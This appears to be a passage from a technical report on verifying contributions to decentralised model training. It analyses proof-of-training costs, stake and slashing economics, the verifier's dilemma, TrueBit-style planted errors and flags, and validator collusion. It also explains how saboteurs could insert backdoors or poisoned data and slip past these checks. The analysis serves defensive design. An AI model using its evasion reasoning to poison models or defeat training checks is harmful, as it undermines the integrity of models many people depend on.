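These proofs leave no tolerance for a forger to exploit and don't require trust in a chip, but constructing them takes a very large amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues, who considered such proofs as a defence against their own attack, note that for a calculation with $n$ elementary operations, most systems need work proportional to $n\log n$, an overhead they call overwhelming. Su and colleagues also consider current systems too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.

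If proving a computation takes 10,000 times as much work as running it, the low end of Arun and colleagues' estimate, a contributor would need about 14 months to prove one hour of training on the same hardware. Proving only one randomly chosen step in 10,000 would reduce the extra work to about as much as the training itself, but a saboteur who cheated in one step would then escape detection 9,999 times out of 10,000.

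Like attestation and replication, even a complete proof of training would not detect poison that was in the data from the beginning. Keeping private documents secret would also prevent anyone from finding the poisoned ones among them.

### From one trainer to many

Choi et al. and Su et al. designed their methods for one trainer who produces a whole model. Jia et al. also considered shared training, but their experiments and both published replies concern a single model owner.

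An open run makes some forgeries harder. The organiser supplies the starting parameters for each round, so nobody has to test whether they look random. If the organiser also fixes the learning rate and assigns the data, a contributor can't claim tiny steps to hide invented checkpoints, or make a few huge ones to attract the verifier's attention. A run that uses Gauntlet has much less of this protection because it leaves these choices to contributors.

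A free-rider in an open run may be able to copy another contributor's update, although it has no finished model to work back from. It could then invent checkpoints that lead from the shared model to the copied result. If the organiser has given each contributor different data, a verifier who repeats a segment with the data assigned to the free-rider should get a result that doesn't match the invented checkpoints.

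The number of proofs grows quickly, however, because each one covers only one contributor's work in one round, after which averaging changes the model. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, at nearly 12 million per update, so it would require proofs for over 90,000 updates. Someone would also have to check every average. A test that wrongly rejected only one honest update in 1,000 would still produce more than 90 false alarms.

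A verifier couldn't reconstruct a contributor's final parameters from a compressed update like those in Covenant-72B, so it couldn't calculate a gradient at them. The contributor would have to save and commit to a full copy of its model in every round. For the overfitting test, the verifier would have to examine each update before averaging, since the averaged model has just been trained on everyone's data.

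In a pipeline, a contributor can't repeat its own work from its parameters and the training text alone, because it also needs the activations and gradients that its neighbours sent. A log would have to include these or their hashes, and the neighbours would have to confirm that they were genuine.

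## Stakes and slashing

A check that catches only one fake in 20 can still deter cheating if getting caught is expensive enough. Some networks therefore ask participants for a stake, a deposit that they get back when they leave. Slashing means taking some or all of it as a penalty. Long describes an arrangement in which contributors put down a small stake before they send a gradient. Somebody recalculates a few of the gradients, allowing for rounding differences, and the network destroys the stake behind any wrong gradient.

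### How large a stake has to be

Suppose a task pays $r$ and costs an honest contributor $c$, mostly in electricity and wear on the hardware. Faking it costs $c'$. With probability $q$, a validator checks the task and catches the fake, and the contributor loses both the pay and a stake $S$. An honest contributor earns $r-c$. A cheat earns on average

$$(1-q)\,r-qS-c'$$

so cheating doesn't pay if

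$$q(r+S)>c-c'$$

Cheating earns less on average than honest work when $q(r+S) > c-c'$. The left side is the cheat's average loss from getting caught, and the right side is what it saves by not doing the work. Suppose a task pays $r=10$, doing the work costs $c=8$, faking it costs $c'=0$, and validators catch a fraction $q=0.05$ of fakes. Then $r+S$ must exceed 160, so the stake $S$ must exceed 150, or 15 times the pay for the task. If validators catch only 1% of fakes, the stake must exceed 790.

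This is the stake for a single task. If one stake of 150 covers 50 tasks that are still open to checks, a contributor who fakes all 50 saves 400. The validator has a 92% chance of catching at least one fake, but it can take the stake only once. On average, the contributor loses about 138 from the stake and 25 in pay, so cheating is profitable again. The network could require a separate stake for every open task, or hold back the pay for all 50 until the checks are over. If the contributor loses all that pay as well as the stake when one fake is caught, the average loss rises to about 600.

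Exclusion can replace a stake, because a banned contributor loses its future profits. Honest work earns 2 per task here, so a contributor who expects to do more than 75 further tasks has more than 150 to lose and needs no deposit. This works in a whitelisted run, but in a permissionless one the contributor can return under a new name.

### What false accusations cost

Rounding differences can make honest work look wrong. Suppose a check always catches a fake but also fails honest work with probability $a$. The stake then has to be slightly larger, since honest contributors sometimes lose it too. At the smallest stake that still deters cheating, an honest contributor loses on average

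$$\frac{a}{1-a}(c-c')$$

per task. Checking more often doesn't change this amount, because it allows a smaller stake.

In one test, Su and colleagues' gradient check rejected 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, honest contributors lose an average of 0.09 per task, or about 4% of their profit, but the loss falls only on those who are wrongly slashed. A contributor who does 1,000 tasks faces about 50 checks and has a 42% chance of at least one wrongful slashing. Each one wipes out the profit from 81 tasks. If one check in five wrongly failed honest work, honest contributors would earn nothing on average. An exact comparison like Verde's would avoid these errors.

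### When the cheat has something else to gain

A saboteur may do all the work, so that it saves nothing by cheating, and expect an outside gain $G$ from a planted backdoor. The condition becomes

$$q(r+S)>G$$

With a gain of $G=10{,}000$ and the same 5% chance of getting caught, the stake must exceed 199,990 if the saboteur keeps the gain even when a validator catches the attack. If the organiser always removes a backdoor that it catches, a stake of about 190,000 is enough.

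An organiser can't tell in advance who the saboteur is, so every participant would have to deposit about 200,000 to do tasks that pay 10. The organiser also can't reliably estimate the saboteur's gain, $G$. A free-rider can save at most the cost of the work, which the organiser knows roughly, but a backdoor in a widely used model might be worth millions to somebody. If the poison was already in the assigned data, the chance of detection, $q$, is zero and no stake is large enough.

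Long points out that outsiders who considered a model dangerous could repeatedly join its training run, send bad gradients and accept the loss of their stakes. He sees this as a possible emergency brake on a run that nobody can switch off, but a rich competitor could use the same method against a harmless model.

### The verifier's dilemma

Validators also have costs, and a rational validator will check only if checking is profitable. Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and colleagues described this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, in 2015 for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. At the time, computers called miners competed to add transactions to its record. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) explains that the miner that added a transaction earned a fee, while the others were supposed to check it without payment. A miner that did a long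 check fell behind in the race for the next reward, but one that skipped it might build on an invalid record and lose the reward anyway. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) also attributes the dilemma to the lack of payment for checking.

Simply paying validators doesn't solve it, because they can collect the fee and approve everything unseen. A bounty for each fake gives them a reason to look, but only if there are fakes to find. If a check costs $v$, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tasks are fake and the bounty is $B$, checking pays only if

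$$\varepsilon B>v$$

If checking a task costs 8 and one task in 1,000 is fake, the bounty for catching a fake must exceed 8,000 for checking to be profitable. Stakes that deter more cheating make fakes rarer, so the bounty has to be larger.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that no payment scheme can make honesty the best choice for both contributors and validators if checking costs anything and validators report only "success" or "fail". If every contributor is honest, every check succeeds, so a validator does better by reporting success without checking. Once validators stop checking, contributors have a reason to cheat.

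In a simple model with one contributor and one validator, some cheating continues at equilibrium. The validator is indifferent between checking and not checking when the share of fakes is $v/B$, where $v$ is the cost of a check and $B$ is the bounty for catching a fake. If a check costs 8 and the bounty is the cheat's stake of 150, that share is about 5%. Raising the stake without raising the bounty doesn't reduce the share of fakes, because the validator responds by checking less often.

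### Planted errors and jackpots

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit, a system for having strangers run programs too large for Ethereum, around errors that the system plants itself:

1. The contributor prepares a correct result and a wrong one.
2. A random draw that validators can't predict decides which one it has to publish. On average, it has to publish the wrong one once in 1,000 tasks. It then gets paid for the wrong result and would lose money by publishing the right one.
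3. A validator who reports a planted error wins a jackpot.
4. If a validator reports any other error, the two sides narrow their disagreement down to one small step, much as in Verde, and Ethereum's miners decide who is right. The loser pays.

The jackpot gives validators a reason to check every task, even if no contributor ever cheats, but it has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. If each check costs 8 and one task in 1,000 contains a planted error, the jackpot must be at least 8,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner fund it with a tax on customers, which they estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. A training run with a tax in that range would cost at least six times as much as one without it.

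Large jackpots also attract fraud. Suppose the stake is 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) and the expected jackpot is 1,000. One person could submit a false result under one name, report it under another and make a profit of 990. TrueBit therefore requires stakes larger than the expected jackpot. It also reduces the total payout as more validators claim it, so claiming under extra names doesn't help.

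Verde relies on at least one honest participant. Teutsch and Reitwießner doubt that anyone in a large public system would keep checking without a reward, so TrueBit instead assumes that everyone wants to maximise profit and that the miners judge disputes correctly. A saboteur who is prepared to lose money breaks the first assumption.

### Flags instead of errors

A planted error would spoil every later step of training, so Zhao and colleagues use a harmless variation instead, which they call a flag. The contributor divides a training job into stages, each with an assigned random seed that determines the order of its examples. In some secretly chosen stages, the contributor uses one of two alternative seeds instead, which train the model just as well but give a slightly different result.

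The contributor publishes hashes of its checkpoints and of its list of flags. Five validators then jointly pick some stages at random, repeat them and report whether each is normal, a flag of the first kind or one of the second. A validator who identifies a flag correctly earns a reward, and one whose report disagrees with the majority loses twice that amount.

Suppose a fifth of the stages are flags, repeating a stage costs 1 and the reward for finding a flag is 12. An honest validator repeats a normal stage once and a flagged stage twice, so it spends an average of 1.2 per stage, earns 2.4 and makes a profit of 1.2. A lazy validator who always reports "normal" loses 24 on every flag, or an average of 4.8 per stage. Zhao and colleagues calculated that without flags, a validator would often do better to check 20 or 30 stages instead of the required 50, even if a substantial share of contributors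 cheated.

The flags create a new way to cheat, because a contributor can list a fake stage as a flag. A validator who finds that a stage is neither normal nor one kind of flag will assume it is the other kind rather than check a third time. With five honest validators, the vote therefore exposes a fake stage only half the time.

Zhao and colleagues show that checking a few stages can be enough to deter faking even without a stake, because a contributor caught faking one stage loses its pay for the whole job. Suppose a job has 1,000 stages and pays twice what it costs to run, and validators check ten of the stages. Faking one stage saves 0.1% of the cost but carries a 0.5% chance of losing the pay, which is an average loss of 1% of the cost.

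The tests of the scheme used two small image models on a computer with an RTX 4090 gaming card. Proofs that were false throughout always failed. When validators checked 50 of 1,000 stages, each needed 6.1% of the time training took, so five together needed about 31%. For the larger model, each validator also had to receive 658 megabytes of data, about four times the size of the model.

The scheme depends on strong assumptions: most validators are honest, few contributors cheat, and repeating a stage gives the same result as the original. For contributors with different GPUs, Zhao and colleagues suggest high-precision arithmetic and a very small tolerance, but they don't report a test on mixed hardware.

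Zhao and colleagues also assume that contributors care only about their pay. They give a limit on how many stages an attacker with another motive can falsify, but otherwise leave such attackers to future work. With 50 checks in 1,000 stages, one validator has a 99% chance of exposing an attacker only if the attacker falsifies at least about 184 stages. They suggest looking more closely at stages with unusually large changes, but this would probably miss a backdoor that the attacker adds gradually.

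### Rules on actual networks

Networks often use "penalty" to mean different things. A contributor can lose its pay, its place in the run or its stake, but only the loss of stake is slashing. The table compares three networks that have trained models or planned to, and one that only runs finished models.

| Network | Who deposits a stake | What leads to a penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
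| Gensyn, 2022 design | Contributors, validators and people who check the validators | Losing a dispute over training or checking | The blockchain, by repeating the disputed operation |
| Templar's runs on Bittensor | Validators | Dishonest or faulty scoring | Bittensor's rules for validators |
| Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 | Unclear | Handing in answers that fail a check | Prime Intellect's trusted validators |
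| Inference.net, test version | Operators of the machines and people who lend them tokens | Severe violations | Authorities that the network designates |

Gensyn's *Litepaper* (2022) has the most detailed plan for using stakes in training. Validators repeat parts of a proof-of-learning, and "whistleblowers" check the validators. To give whistleblowers a reason to keep checking, the system plants errors that pay a jackpot when found. Gensyn now marks this design as out of date, and later attacks broke the original proof-of-learning it was based on.

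Gensyn has since moved away from shared training. Its current documentation lists its reinforcement-learning network as an archived test product, with no official training groups running. Its tool for reproducible calculation covers running models, not training them. According to Gensyn's roadmap, real money would enter the network only at its final launch, so contributors to the test version probably had nothing of value to lose. *Gensyn's Vision*, a description of the project by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, lists a prediction-style information market as the product that went live in April 2026.

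Lidin and colleagues leave the details of validators' penalties to Bittensor's documentation. Contributors whom Gauntlet penalises lose pay and influence, but not money they deposited.

It is unclear whether any of Prime Intellect's penalties, including the 37 in its data-generation project, came out of a deposit. Psyche's stake rules, if it has any, are also unclear. Its Consilience run admitted only whitelisted participants, so the organisers could remove cheats without holding a deposit from them. It is therefore unclear whether any of these four networks has ever slashed the stake of someone training a model.

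Inference.net's rules are clearer, although they cover a test with worthless tokens. According to its security guide, *Network Security*, designated authorities can suspend an operator during an investigation and slash its stake for a severe violation. They can't slash tokens that other people have lent to the operator. This protects the lenders, but it means an operator with a large total stake may have little of its own money at risk.

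### Damage that appears later

A stake is useful only while the network still holds it. A validator can expose a skipped calculation within hours, but a backdoor may come to light only after people have used the finished model for months. By then, the saboteur may have withdrawn its stake. Holding stakes for longer is expensive for the other contributors. At an interest rate of 5%, locking up 150 for a year costs a contributor 7.50, while locking up 200,000 costs 10,000.

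A stake held in the network's own token can also lose value in the meantime. A 15% fall, like TAO's when Covenant AI left Bittensor, would reduce a stake of 150 to 127.50, too little to deter the free-rider in the first example.

### Validators who cheat

Stakes give validators power over other people's money. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, one validator who colludes with the contributor reduces the chance of exposing a fake stage from 1/2 to 5/16, and two reduce it to 1/8. The validators would have to check four times as many stages to make up for two colluders. Three colluders have a majority, so they can approve anything or reject honest work.

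A bounty paid out of slashed stakes creates a motive for false accusations. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) therefore combines rewards for finding errors with penalties for false alarms. The bounty also helps a cheat that owns a validator. If the accuser receives half the stake, the cheat can accuse itself under another name as soon as somebody else starts to investigate, and get half its money back. The stake would then have to exceed 300 instead of 150 to have the same effect. If the accuser receives the whole stake, the cheat might lose only its pay. Destroying the stake, as in Long's description, avoids both problems, but the network then needs another way to pay for checks.

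### Contributors without savings

Long notes that stakes require contributors to supply money as well as computing power. A deposit of 15 times the pay for each open task may be a greater obstacle than the hardware for somebody who wants to lend a gaming PC. Wealthy contributors can take on more tasks at once and more easily survive a wrongful slashing.

Holding back pay is easier on newcomers than requiring a stake up front. A contributor who starts with nothing and leaves all its pay with the network has built up 150 after 15 tasks. Meanwhile, it still has to cover its electricity bill, and the network has to check its early tasks more often because a cheat has little to lose. At the start, when only the 10 earned from one task is at risk, validators would have to catch 80% of fakes to make cheating unprofitable.

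A project cannot penalise unpaid volunteers by withholding pay, but they also have no financial reason to skip the work. A stake would therefore mainly defend against saboteurs, and it would have to be far larger than most volunteers could afford.
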